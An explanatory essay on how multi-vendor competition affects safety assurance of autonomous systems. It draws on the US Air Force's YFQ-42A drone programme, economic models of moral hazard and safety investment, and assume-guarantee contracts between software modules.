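# Does multi-vendor competition help or hinder the safety assurance of autonomous systems?

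## What multi-vendor competition and safety assurance mean

An autonomous system is a vehicle or machine, such as a drone, crewless patrol boat or driverless car, that senses, decides and acts for some period without a person controlling each action. A buyer can get a complete system from one firm or have one assembled from parts from competing firms. US law now pushes military buyers towards the second approach, mainly to save money and speed up upgrades. The effect on safety is less clear, partly because people use "multi-vendor" to mean several different things.

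The YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet, is an example of an autonomous system with parts from more than one vendor. General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, an American drone maker, builds the airframe and autopilot, while Collins Aerospace makes Sidekick, the software that decides what the aircraft does on its task. The jet is built for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which plans to fly such jets alongside crewed fighters. Sidekick first flew on the YFQ-42A in February 2026. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), the test team switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console, and an operator then sent commands that the aircraft carried out for more than four hours.

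### One aircraft, two makers

If the operator orders the jet to patrol an area, Sidekick calculates where to fly and when to turn, and sends the turn command to the autopilot. The autopilot calculates how far to move the control surfaces and moves them, while keeping the aircraft stable. Engineers call this chain of software, from sensor data to action, the autonomy stack. Its usual layers are perception (what is out there), prediction (what it will do next), planning (what the vehicle should do about it) and control (making the vehicle do it).

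Two companies supply the YFQ-42A's autonomy software, divided roughly between planning and control. One supplies mission autonomy, which decides what an uncrewed vehicle does on its task. The other supplies vehicle control software, which is safety-critical and keeps the vehicle stable and within its limits. The Air Force calls the control software "flight autonomy", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) describes mission autonomy as an "AI pilot" that governs flight autonomy.

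Sidekick and the autopilot are modules, meaning parts with their own jobs that engineers can change without redesigning everything else. An interface is the boundary where two modules connect, whether by bolts, power or data. Here it carries mostly data. An interface is open if its specification is available to any supplier. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compares an open interface to a wall socket, which lets any brand of appliance work in any American home because all the makers build to the same socket.

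Sidekick connects to the YFQ-42A through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a specification that the Air Force owns. An Air Force colonel described the approach as "mission autonomy sold separately", as Taylor (2025) reported in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*. Most of the other interfaces in this "open" aircraft can stay private. GAO notes that a weapon may contain hundreds or thousands of interfaces, and that opening them all would be costly and impractical. It advises opening the ones next to modules that are likely to change or fail, or that have to work with other equipment.

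Buyers split a system into modules to avoid vendor lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier because changing supplier costs too much. GAO has criticized the Pentagon for often developing weapons that only one contractor can update or maintain. The official remedy is the modular open systems approach (MOSA), the US military policy of building systems from separable modules joined by open interfaces. Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines MOSA as a technical and commercial strategy and lists its intended benefits as lower cost, shorter schedules, opportunities to upgrade, better interoperability and easier upkeep. Safety is not on the list. This does not make the policy unsafe, but a programme can satisfy the definition without anyone assessing how modularity affects the risk of an accident.

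The integrator is the organisation that joins the modules into one aircraft and is responsible for how they work together. The U.S. Air Force gives this job to the airframe maker, according to its briefing slides, *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025). For the YFQ-42A, that is General Atomics, which has to fit software that it did not write and may not be able to inspect in full.

### Safety, and the evidence for it

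Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, and the evidence that results. This definition draws on the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim is or will be achieved" (quoted in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, 2024). Assurance differs from safety because an aircraft may be safe although nobody has the evidence to show it, and an aircraft with extensive safety evidence may still crash.

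Engineers often present safety evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, taken from a British defence standard, ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". For the YFQ-42A, the top claim might be that the jet is acceptably safe for test flights over the California desert. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the autopilot keeps control in gusts and that the operator can step in. Calculations, simulations and flight records would support those claims in turn. Moving the jet to a busy civil airport would mean redoing much of the argument, even if the software stayed the same.

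When two firms build the aircraft, the safety argument is divided too. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes three linked arguments. A component supplier argues that its component has certain safety properties, the manufacturer uses that argument to claim that the whole system is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the operator argues the same for the way it actually uses the system. Here those three would be Collins, General Atomics and the Air Force. The weak points are the assumptions that one party makes and another must satisfy. For example, Collins might argue that Sidekick is safe provided the autopilot rejects any turn that the airframe cannot withstand. General Atomics would then have to know about that condition and ensure that it is met.

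The Department of Defense (2025), in its guidebook on MOSA, makes certified conformance to interface standards one of the policy's five "pillars". Conformance shows that modules exchange data in the agreed form, but not that the combination is safe. The guidebook also lists reusable test data and lighter test requirements among the benefits of modularity. However, test data from one aircraft support a conclusion about another only if the two do not differ in any way that affects that conclusion.

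The Air Force hopes for something similar from A-GRA. In its slides, it promises that adding new capability will have less effect on airworthiness approval. The idea is that if the autopilot's approval can stand while the mission software changes, there is less recertification, the approval work that engineers and authorities must repeat after part of an approved system changes. How far this works depends on how well the boundary isolates the autopilot from any commands the new software sends it.

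On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, hurting nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this prototype, the firm's president told Aviation Week in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The first known loss of an aircraft in this mixed-vendor programme therefore came from a fault inside one module, made by the same company as the airframe. Any case the test team had for flying that day depended on the autopilot calculating weight and balance correctly.

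### Three arrangements under one word

"Multi-vendor" can describe a contest, a mixed vehicle or a mixed fleet, and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme contains all of them.

In a contest, rivals bid and one wins. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins are competing to supply the programme's mission autonomy, with a final selection due by summer 2027, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026). A contest should change the quality and price of the module on offer, and it lets the buyer compare rival products on similar tasks, which is impossible with a sole supplier. It does not by itself add an interface to the aircraft. The pressure on quality and price may ease once the winner has the contract, although the Air Force has tried to prevent that by keeping a pool of six firms to which it can award software licences at any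 point over six years. Much depends on what the buyer pays for. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets the needs and feedback of its own troops, who will notice clumsy software at once but are unlikely to notice a fault that occurs once in ten thousand flights.

A mixed vehicle, such as the YFQ-42A with Sidekick, combines parts from several firms, so a misunderstanding between two firms can create a hazard within a single machine. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Two aircraft types and three software products make six pairings, and software from all six firms in the pool would make twelve. Each pairing that the Air Force wants to fly needs some assurance of its own, unless engineers can show that evidence from one carries over to another. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page says users can swap autonomy software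 between aircraft in hours rather than months. That claim covers installation, and showing that the new pairing is safe may take longer.

In a mixed fleet, two interchangeable products serve side by side. General Atomics and Anduril began as competitors for the programme's airframe, and in June 2026 the Air Force bought from both. Buying both is expected to make the fleet more resilient. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that airmen kept flying Anduril's YFQ-44A while General Atomics' YFQ-42A stood down for six weeks after its crash. But each type needs its own assurance work, and flying hours accumulate separately, so experience with each builds up more slowly. A mixed fleet also protects only against faults in the modules that differ. If the 2027 selection puts a single software product on both aircraft, a serious fault in that product could ground the whole fleet.

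None of this would have prevented the April crash. An Air Force official's remark that the programme "never missed a beat" seems fair about the schedule, but it has no bearing on whether either aircraft is safe.

### Dividing the question

The question of whether competition helps or hinders safety assurance combines three narrower ones that could easily have different answers: whether competition improves each module, whether mixing suppliers adds hazards at the interfaces, and whether having several vendors strengthens or weakens outside scrutiny and accountability.

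A firm that can lose its customer has a reason to find and fix faults in its modules, but also to ship early and to spend its effort on the features that evaluators can see. General Atomics had a strong rival when its autopilot failed in the April crash, but nobody can say whether a sole supplier, under less pressure, would have caught the error.

Interfaces are a worry because two modules can each meet their own specification and still fail together when one firm assumed something the other never knew. For example, a new missile load might shift the aircraft's balance, and the autopilot might get the new limits while the mission autonomy goes on planning turns by the old ones. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, where the difficulties raised included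 integrating subsystems and showing that off-the-shelf components meet safety standards. The workshop collected opinions rather than measurements. A single firm also has interfaces between its own departments, so the question is how much more hazard a boundary between companies creates than a boundary between departments.

Competition's effects on modules and on interfaces need separate estimates, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose an aircraft has two modules with equal failure rates and one interface between them, and failures are rare enough that the rates add. If competition cuts each module's failure rate by a fifth but mixing suppliers doubles the interface's, the aircraft becomes safer only if the interface originally failed less than two-fifths as often as one module. The outcome depends on all of these figures, so evidence that competition yields better modules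 cannot by itself show that it yields safer aircraft.

Having several vendors can increase scrutiny, because an integrator has to examine its suppliers' claims and a buyer that owns the interface can test modules itself. But firms also guard their trade secrets, and accountability suffers when each can blame another for a failure. Responsibility for the April crash was easy to assign because General Atomics made the airframe and the autopilot and integrated the system. If Sidekick had sent a bad command and the autopilot had obeyed it, both makers could have argued that their own module did what its specification required. The integrator may also have a conflict of interest. Anduril builds the YFQ-44A and has to make a rival's software work well on it, while competing for the software contract with a product that would replace the rival's.

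### Why the evidence is indirect

Mixed-vendor autonomous vehicles have had too few accidents to compare with those of single-vendor ones, which would be the obvious way to answer these questions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that Sidekick first flew on the YFQ-42A in February 2026, and that Shield AI's rival product, Hivemind, first flew on the YFQ-44A the same month. Both aircraft had fired a missile at a digital target by the end of November. They are due to take part in a validation exercise in December, and the Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release "limited details" about it (*Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026).

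A short run of accident-free flights is weak evidence of safety. If *n* independent flights pass without an accident, the highest accident rate *p* compatible with that record at 95 per cent confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. A hundred accident-free flights therefore leave room for an accident rate of about 3 per cent. Showing that interface failures cause fewer than one accident in 100,000 flights would take about 300,000 accident-free flights. The Air Force wants a little over 150 of these aircraft by the end of the decade, and 150 aircraft each flying once a day would need about five and a half years to complete that many flights. This calculation also assumes that the software stays the same throughout, although open interfaces are attractive because they allow it to change.

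Most of what the public hears comes from the parties to the deal. General Atomics called the Sidekick integration seamless but did not report how many faults its engineers encountered. In *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the U.S. Air Force treated the early flights as proof that it was not tied to a single vendor. The flights are decent evidence for that but weak evidence about safety, since a few flights would probably look the same whether the rate of dangerous interface faults were one in a thousand or one in a million.

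Much of the useful record therefore comes from older technologies. The Pentagon has encouraged open specifications for weapon electronics for some thirty years, so there is a long history of aircraft carrying hardware and software from different makers. Rival military jet engines have in some cases served side by side, and huge numbers of cars have been built from suppliers' parts, with public records of what went wrong. Lessons about contracts, blame and suppliers' incentives probably carry over quite well to autonomous systems, because they concern companies. Lessons about interfaces carry over less well, because an engine has a fairly fixed job that its maker can test on a stand. Mission autonomy software has to choose what to do in situations that nobody listed beforehand, and it may send the autopilot requests that neither system's maker ever tried.

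## What economic theory predicts

The economic case for competition starts with hold-up, in which one side makes an investment that is worth little outside the relationship and the other side uses that fact to get better terms. For example, an air force that has bought a hundred drones with one firm's mission software has trained its crews on the software and paid engineers to approve it. Replacing the software would mean paying for much of that again, so the air force cannot credibly threaten to leave. The supplier knows this and can raise the price of updates or take a year to make a repair.

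Hold-up affects safety as well as price. Tracking down a rare fault costs the supplier money and earns it nothing extra from a customer that will stay anyway. If the supplier also keeps the design data to itself, the air force may be unable to judge how serious the fault is or to hire anyone else to investigate.

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of research on switching costs, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) point out that sellers compete in advance for this power over locked-in buyers, with introductory offers and price wars. That contest can be fiercer than ordinary competition between compatible products, so a locked-in buyer may still get a good deal over the life of a contract. This is less reassuring for safety, because an air force can benefit from a low introductory price but will struggle to specify in a contract how quickly the supplier must fix a fault nobody has foreseen.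 Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably seek incompatibility too often, and they favour policies that promote compatibility, as MOSA does.

An open interface removes only part of the cost of switching suppliers. Suppose an air force would have to spend $40 million on engineering to connect a rival's software to its fleet, and another $30 million on recertification. The current supplier can then charge up to $70 million more than an equally good rival before the air force gains by switching. If an open interface cuts the engineering cost to $5 million, the supplier can still charge up to $35 million more, mostly because of recertification. To reduce that premium further, the buyer has to make recertification cheaper, either by showing that old evidence still holds for the new pairing of software and fleet or by checking less. Both save the same money, so a buyer keen to keep its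 suppliers competing has a motive to test newcomers too lightly.

### When rivals compete on safety

Freedom to switch helps safety only if the buyer can tell which product is safer. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) begins with a textbook model in which buyers can tell, and the number of rivals makes no difference to safety. In this model, a product with safety level *x* costs *c*(*x*) to make and causes expected harm *h*(*x*), and a safer product costs more and causes less harm. The firm bears *h*(*x*) either by compensating its customers or, if it doesn't have to, because informed customers reduce what they will pay by exactly that amount. Either way, the firm earns most by minimising *c*(*x*) + *h*(*x*), so a monopolist and a firm with fifty rivals choose the same *x*. Both would include a feature that costs $3 per unit and prevents $5 of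 expected harm.

Two of the assumptions behind this result don't hold for autonomous systems. The first is that safety costs a fixed amount per unit. Most safety work on software is done before the first sale and costs the same for ten copies as for a thousand. Daughety and Reinganum also model this case, with firms that choose a safety level, see their rivals' choices and then decide how much to produce. In their model, when there are more firms in the market, each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety work, so each does less of it. Making the products closer substitutes shrinks the demand for each, which discourages safety spending, but it also lets a safer firm take more sales from its rivals, which encourages it.

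If a monopolist's return on a little extra safety is 100 in their model, two firms with loosely similar products get as little as 84 each, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable products get 89. Three interchangeable rivals get 75 each, and ten get 33. Each rival therefore invests less in safety than a monopolist would. This is not always a loss to society, because rivals duplicate each other's design work and, with enough close competitors, can even spend more on safety than is worthwhile. For the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the model suggests that a company that wins the whole fleet has more incentive to invest in safety than two suppliers that split it equally, because the sole winner can spread its safety work over twice as many aircraft.

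The assumption that buyers can see safety matters even more. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Baumann and Friehe in which buyers cannot see it, so they pay for the level of safety they expect rather than the level they get. A firm that spends more on safety then wins no sales from its rivals, and firms under-invest. Heavier damages can correct this. In that model, the best damages are 1 + 1/(*n* + 1) times the harm, where *n* is the number of firms, or four-thirds with two firms. With no liability, firms would spend nothing on safety that nobody can observe.

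Buyers who cannot observe safety directly can partly rely on reputation. Ganuza, Gómez and Robles model a customer that stops buying after an accident for just long enough to make carelessness unprofitable. A locked-in buyer cannot make that threat. But competition can also weaken a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. In *Competition, product safety, and product liability*, Chen and Hua (2015) find that closer competition lowers prices, so a firm gains less from keeping its good name. They find no simple rule for the effect of adding competitors.

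Buyers of autonomous systems fall between these cases, since they can see how well the software flies but not its rare faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained that when an employer pays for the tasks it can measure, the worker shifts effort away from the others. A contest judged on demonstrations could therefore improve flying while making the systems less safe, unless the buyer also scores the safety evidence.

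Racing adds time pressure. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The safe choice moves a company forward one step and the unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also has a higher payoff in every round, 2.4 against 1.0 if the rival plays safe and 2.0 against 0.6 if the rival plays unsafe. Its only drawback is a risk that builds up privately. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in an idealised race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

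These games model companies racing to build advanced AI, and they include no customer who inspects the product and rejects it. A buyer that did so could make the unsafe choice a losing one. The games may best fit the early phase of a procurement, when a firm fears losing the contract if it misses a demonstration. A sole supplier can also face a hard deadline, but it has no rival that might meet the deadline first.

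### Two suppliers and one accident

Once the buyer has picked good suppliers and combined their parts in one vehicle, the vehicle's safety depends on each firm's work, which neither the buyer nor the other firm can fully see. Holmstrom (1981) studied this kind of problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the consequences.

Suppose an accident costs $100 million and has a probability of 0.05 without extra safety work. Each of two suppliers can lower that probability by 0.02√*x* by spending *x* million dollars, so the first dollars reduce the risk most. A supplier that would bear the whole loss avoids an expected 100 × 0.02√*x* = 2√*x* million dollars. It keeps spending until another dollar saves only a dollar, which happens at *x* = 1. If both suppliers do this, the probability falls to 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.01. If they split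 the loss equally, each avoids only √*x* million dollars and stops at *x* = 0.25, so the probability falls only to 0.03.

| Who makes the modules and who pays | Spending on each module ($ million) | Accident probability | Spending plus expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety work | 0 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Two firms, each bears half the loss | 0.25 | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| Two firms, one bears the whole loss | 1 and 0 | 0.03 | 4.0 |
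| Two firms, each bears the full loss | 1 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| One firm makes both and bears the full loss | 1 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| One firm makes both and bears a fifth of the loss | 0.04 | 0.042 | 4.3 |

Changing how the loss is split does not help. A supplier that bears a share *s* of the loss lowers the probability by 0.02*s*, and the shares add up to one, so the two firms together always lower it by 0.02. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes, gives the general proof. When nobody can tell who slacked, a scheme has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each member, so with *n* members the total cut must be about *n* times the damage that one slacker does. A scheme that only divides up the actual loss cannot take away that much.

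This is a good argument for buying the whole vehicle from one firm, which has no other supplier to share the loss with, provided the firm bears enough of the loss. In the example, one firm making both modules does better than two firms splitting the loss equally only if it bears more than half of it. If a military customer is locked in to a sole supplier and pays for its own crashed aircraft, the supplier may bear much less than half.

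The example also assumes that the two firms' efforts add up. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) note in their survey of the field, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate*, that free riding weakens when every contribution is essential. Suppose the aircraft is only as safe as its less careful supplier makes it, so that the probability is 0.05 minus 0.04 times the square root of the smaller spend. If one firm spends $1 million, the other now does best to match it, even though it bears only half the loss, and the probability falls to 0.01. But if one firm spends nothing, the other's money would be wasted, so it spends nothing either. Each supplier therefore needs a reason to trust that the other will spend. Where one module guards against faults in the other, free riding should be worse than in the table. For example, a mission software firm that knows the autopilot will block dangerous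 turns has less reason to prevent them itself.

### Restoring the missing care

One remedy is to make each supplier liable for the full $100 million. In the table this lowers the probability to 0.01, but the suppliers then pay $200 million for a $100 million loss. If the buyer keeps all $200 million, it gains $100 million from each crash and has less reason to operate the aircraft carefully. Liability is also limited by what a firm owns. A start-up with $30 million can pay at most three-tenths of the loss, whatever the contract or the law provides, and would spend only $90,000 on safety in this example. Small newcomers are among the firms most likely to enter when interfaces are open.

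An integrator that inspects its suppliers can require the $1 million of safety work in each contract and refuse delivery without it. In the example, this is worth up to $0.5 million, the difference between the 3.5 and 3.0 in the table. If inspection costs more than that, splitting the loss is cheaper. The limit would be higher for accidents that also hurt people outside the contract. The integrator needs its own reason to inspect carefully, which probably means bearing much of the loss itself. Field studies suggest how inspectors behave when they have other interests.

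Competition between vendors can make their products easier to inspect. Holmstrom concluded that "competition per se is worthless" and that competition among agents has merit only as a way of extracting information. If one firm's software loses track of an obstacle in fog, the firm can blame the fog, unless a rival's software tracked the same obstacle in the same fog. The buyer learns this only by running both products through the same tests, so a buyer that owns an open interface but never uses it to compare products gets little of the benefit.

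Holmstrom's solution was a penalty pool, in which an outsider takes money from the team when the result is bad. Suppose each supplier deposits $100 million, and after an accident the buyer gets half the pool to cover its loss and an outsider gets the rest. Each supplier then stands to lose its full deposit and spends $1 million on safety. But the outsider profits from accidents. If it persuaded one supplier to skip its safety work, the probability of an accident would rise from 0.01 to 0.03 and the outsider would expect to gain $2 million. The supplier would save $1 million but expect to lose $2 million more in penalties, so a secret payment of $1.5 million would leave both better off. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, offered this kind of temptation as a reason why such pools are rarer than plain supervision, even though supervision uses up resources.

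Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, raised another difficulty. After a bad result, all the members would rather cancel the agreement and share the money. He showed that if the members dislike risk enough or have enough to lose, a team can do without the outsider by punishing one member chosen at random, the "scapegoat". A "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one randomly chosen member, works in more cases. Neither contract seems likely to appeal to a procurement office, which leaves inspection as the most practical of these remedies.

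### Options gained and knowledge lost

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School gave the best-known economic argument for modularity in *Design Rules* (2000). They treated each module as an option, meaning a right but not an obligation to replace that part. Suppose a vehicle has two modules, and a new version of each is equally likely to be better or worse by 10 points of value. If the buyer must replace both or neither, it gains 20 points a quarter of the time and otherwise gains nothing, so the choice is worth 5 on average. If it can replace each module separately, it keeps only the improvements, and the choice is worth 10 on average.

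The argument assumes that replacing a module is cheap and that the buyer can tell a better version from a worse one. If recertification subtracts 6 points per replacement, the value of choosing separately drops from 10 to 4, and at 10 points it drops to zero. If the buyer can judge performance but not safety, it will pick the better-performing version each time, whether or not that version is safer. Modules that haven't been tested together might also behave differently in combination than when judged separately, in which case the gains would not simply add up.

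Firms that buy modules instead of making them can lose the knowledge needed to tell good ones from bad. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied aircraft engine control systems and concluded that such firms need more knowledge than their own production requires. The technologies in an engine develop at different speeds, and changes in one part affect others in ways nobody predicted, so somebody has to understand the parts well enough to coordinate the suppliers. Prencipe (2000) found that engine makers kept a deep understanding of the inner workings of components they bought, and argued that they needed it to specify, assess, test and integrate those components.

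This does not show that buying modules makes a product less safe, since the engine makers bought parts but kept the knowledge. But keeping knowledge costs money, and a firm that employs engineers who understand an autopilot it no longer makes will look more expensive than a competitor without them. Competition among integrators could therefore reduce the expertise that makes competition among suppliers safe. Mission software probably makes the problem harder, since an integrator may be unable to predict how a learned model will behave even with the full code.

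### What the evidence can test

If these models are right, competition should improve safety where buyers can measure it before they pay, and should do little good, or some harm, where they can see only price and performance. Comparing industries that have good public safety scores with industries that don't can test this, and evidence that competition helps equally in both would count against the models. The up-front-cost model also implies that splitting a given amount of business among more suppliers reduces the safety work each one does.

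Opening an interface should lead to few changes of supplier unless recertification also gets cheaper. Audits of military programmes can show whether buyers with open interfaces actually replace their suppliers. When buyers do switch, it matters whether they reused sound evidence or cut tests.

Accidents caused by mismatched modules should be more common where suppliers share the loss and no integrator inspects their work, and less common where one party can inspect the whole system and bear the full loss. Some accident reports should also describe integrators that had the supplier's documents but could not evaluate them. If most failures between modules happen inside single firms, the boundary between companies matters less than Holmstrom's argument suggests.

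## When safe parts make a safe whole: the engineering theory

Two suppliers can each do all the safety work expected of them and still deliver parts that are dangerous together. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has studied such cases for decades. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that engineers' standard methods miss them because those methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake. She says more and more accidents involve components that all work as designed.

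Her main example is the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. While operators were restarting a reactor, an unforeseen chemical reaction filled it with gas. The liquid in a connected vessel also rose too high, so an automatic system closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. The reactor exploded even though the protective equipment had done what its designers intended.

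John Thomas of MIT, in *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, gives the 1999 loss of the Mars Polar Lander as another accident in which no component failed. The accident review concluded that the touchdown sensors had probably sent a brief false signal when the spacecraft's legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres above the ground, and that the software had stored it. At about 40 metres, the software began to check for a touchdown, found the stored signal and shut down the engines, as it was required to do after a touchdown. The lander then fell to the surface.

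Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system and as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of what it controls and updates that model from feedback. If the feedback is wrong, missing or late, even a controller without defects can issue a dangerous command.

### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when its camera captures an image of a fixed obstacle 50 metres ahead. The perception module takes 0.5 seconds to find and report the obstacle, while the car covers 10 metres. Planning and brake actuation take another 0.3 seconds, or 6 metres. The car then has 34 metres to stop, which requires a steady deceleration of 20² ÷ (2 × 34), or about 5.9 m/s². This is hard braking, but possible on a dry road.

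The planner can get this right only if it can calculate each report's age. The original perception module stamps each report with the time the camera captured the image. The planner compares the stamp with its clock, calculates an age of 0.5 seconds and deducts 10 metres from the reported distance. The car's owner then buys a replacement module from another vendor. It detects obstacles just as well, but it stamps each report with the time the report leaves the module. The planner now calculates an age of zero and deducts nothing, so it plans for 44 metres of braking.

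| | Stamp gives capture time | Stamp gives output time |
|---|---|---|
| Reported distance | 50 m | 50 m |
| Deduction for the report's age | 10 m | 0 m |
| Deduction for planning and actuation | 6 m | 6 m |
| Braking distance in the plan | 34 m | 44 m |
| Planned deceleration | 5.9 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| Real braking distance | 34 m | 34 m |
| Speed at the obstacle | 0 | 9.5 m/s |

Real planners recalculate many times a second, but the error always equals the distance the car covers in half a second, so it shrinks only as the car slows. Even with continuous recalculation and no further delays, the car would brake harder and harder and still hit the obstacle at more than 7 m/s.

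Each module meets its own specification. The perception module reports accurate distances on time, with a time stamp. The planner stops the car before it reaches an obstacle, provided the obstacle is at the distance the planner was given. But in Leveson's terms, the planner's model of the world is wrong, because old feedback was labeled as current.

Two departments of one firm could make the same mistake, but a buyer that changes modules more often has more chances to introduce it. Engineers at a single firm can also inspect both modules to see what the stamp means, while a rival's engineers may have only the interface document. But a specification that other firms must build to may be drafted more carefully than an internal one.

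Dividing a system into modules can also make it safer. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson attribute the safety of air traffic control partly to its division into sectors that barely interact, with tightly controlled handovers between them. Ample spacing between aircraft gives controllers time to correct mistakes. The car could have a similar margin. If the planner aimed to stop 10 metres before every obstacle, then even with the wrong stamp the car would brake at 5.9 m/s² and stop just as it reached the obstacle. However, it would have to brake earlier or harder every time.

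### Writing the assumption down

Engineers can look for such mismatches on paper with assume-guarantee contracts, in which a module's supplier promises a certain behaviour if the module's inputs meet stated conditions. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues developed a version for control systems in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) and used it to prove a safety property for two simulated vehicles driving together. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets.

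*Pacti* (2023) defines contracts formally using sets of behaviours. A behaviour is a record of how the system's quantities change over time, and a module *M* is the set of behaviours it allows. A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* contains the behaviours that meet the assumptions and *G* those that meet the guarantee. The module satisfies the contract if every behaviour in both *M* and *A* is also in *G* (*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*). When an integrator connects modules *M* and *M*′, only the behaviours that both allow can occur, so the combined system is *M* ∩ *M*′.

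The contract for the car's planner might assume that each reported distance is within half a metre of the true distance at the stamped time, and that the stamp is no more than 0.6 seconds old. It would then guarantee that the car stops short of the obstacle if braking at 7 m/s² is enough to do so. The original perception module's guarantee matches these assumptions. The replacement's vendor guarantees only that the distance was right when the camera captured the image, and states that the stamp records when the module output the distance.

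The integrator then checks whether the vendor's guarantee implies the planner's assumption. It does not, because at 20 m/s the true distance at the stamped time is 10 metres less than the reported one, twenty times the tolerance. The integrator learns this before anyone fits the module. At that speed, the half-metre tolerance also allows only 25 milliseconds of error in the timestamp, so if the modules run on separate clocks, their suppliers must promise how closely those clocks agree.

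Contracts also let a new module replace an old one if it guarantees at least as much and assumes no more. A perception module that measures distances more accurately but needs better light fails this test, even though it might win a competition between vendors.

### Where the reasoning fails

This reasoning is sound when every module satisfies its contract, the guarantees imply the assumptions that depend on them, and the contracts cover every way the modules affect each other. Two modules that depend on each other need a separate argument.

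Unstated assumptions are the most obvious gap. If the planner's contract had required only "an accurate distance with a time stamp", the replacement would have passed. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, attributes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to this kind of assumption. The rocket's navigation unit reused software from Ariane 4 that failed to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. The code had worked on Ariane 4, and the developers seem to have assumed that it would work on Ariane 5.

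Experts often fail to list everything that matters. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant, only one case, where a qualified team reviewed the design using HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas supply valve that contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson's own method, STPA, starts from commands instead. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, ask when each command would be unsafe, and then look for ways that could happen. For the car, "the planner orders too little braking" would be one of the first entries, and asking how the planner could have the wrong distance might lead someone to the stamp. The US Army has also had two vendors build the same component from one specification, which is a practical test of what a document leaves open.

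A contract about inputs and outputs does not cover problems caused by shared resources. Suppose the perception module and the planner run on the same computer, and the replacement perception module uses more processor time. Neither contract mentions the processor, and the planner now finishes 0.2 seconds late. The car loses another 4 metres of stopping distance, so it needs to brake at 6.7 m/s² instead of 5.9. Vendors that tested their modules alone would have missed this.

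Circular dependencies are harder. A perception vendor might promise accurate distances provided that the car does not brake so hard that the camera tilts, and a planning vendor might promise gentle braking provided that the distances are accurate. Both promises can be true while the car brakes violently on bad data, because each applies only if the other's outcome holds. Engineers can sometimes solve this by specifying how each condition affects the next instant. If accurate data ensure gentle braking in the next instant, gentle braking ensures accurate data in the instant after that, and the car starts with both, then both continue.

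Finding contracts that allow this is difficult. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) describes designing contracts as much harder than using given ones, especially when the reasoning is circular. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that current modular assurance methods will reach their limits on this problem in fully autonomous cars.

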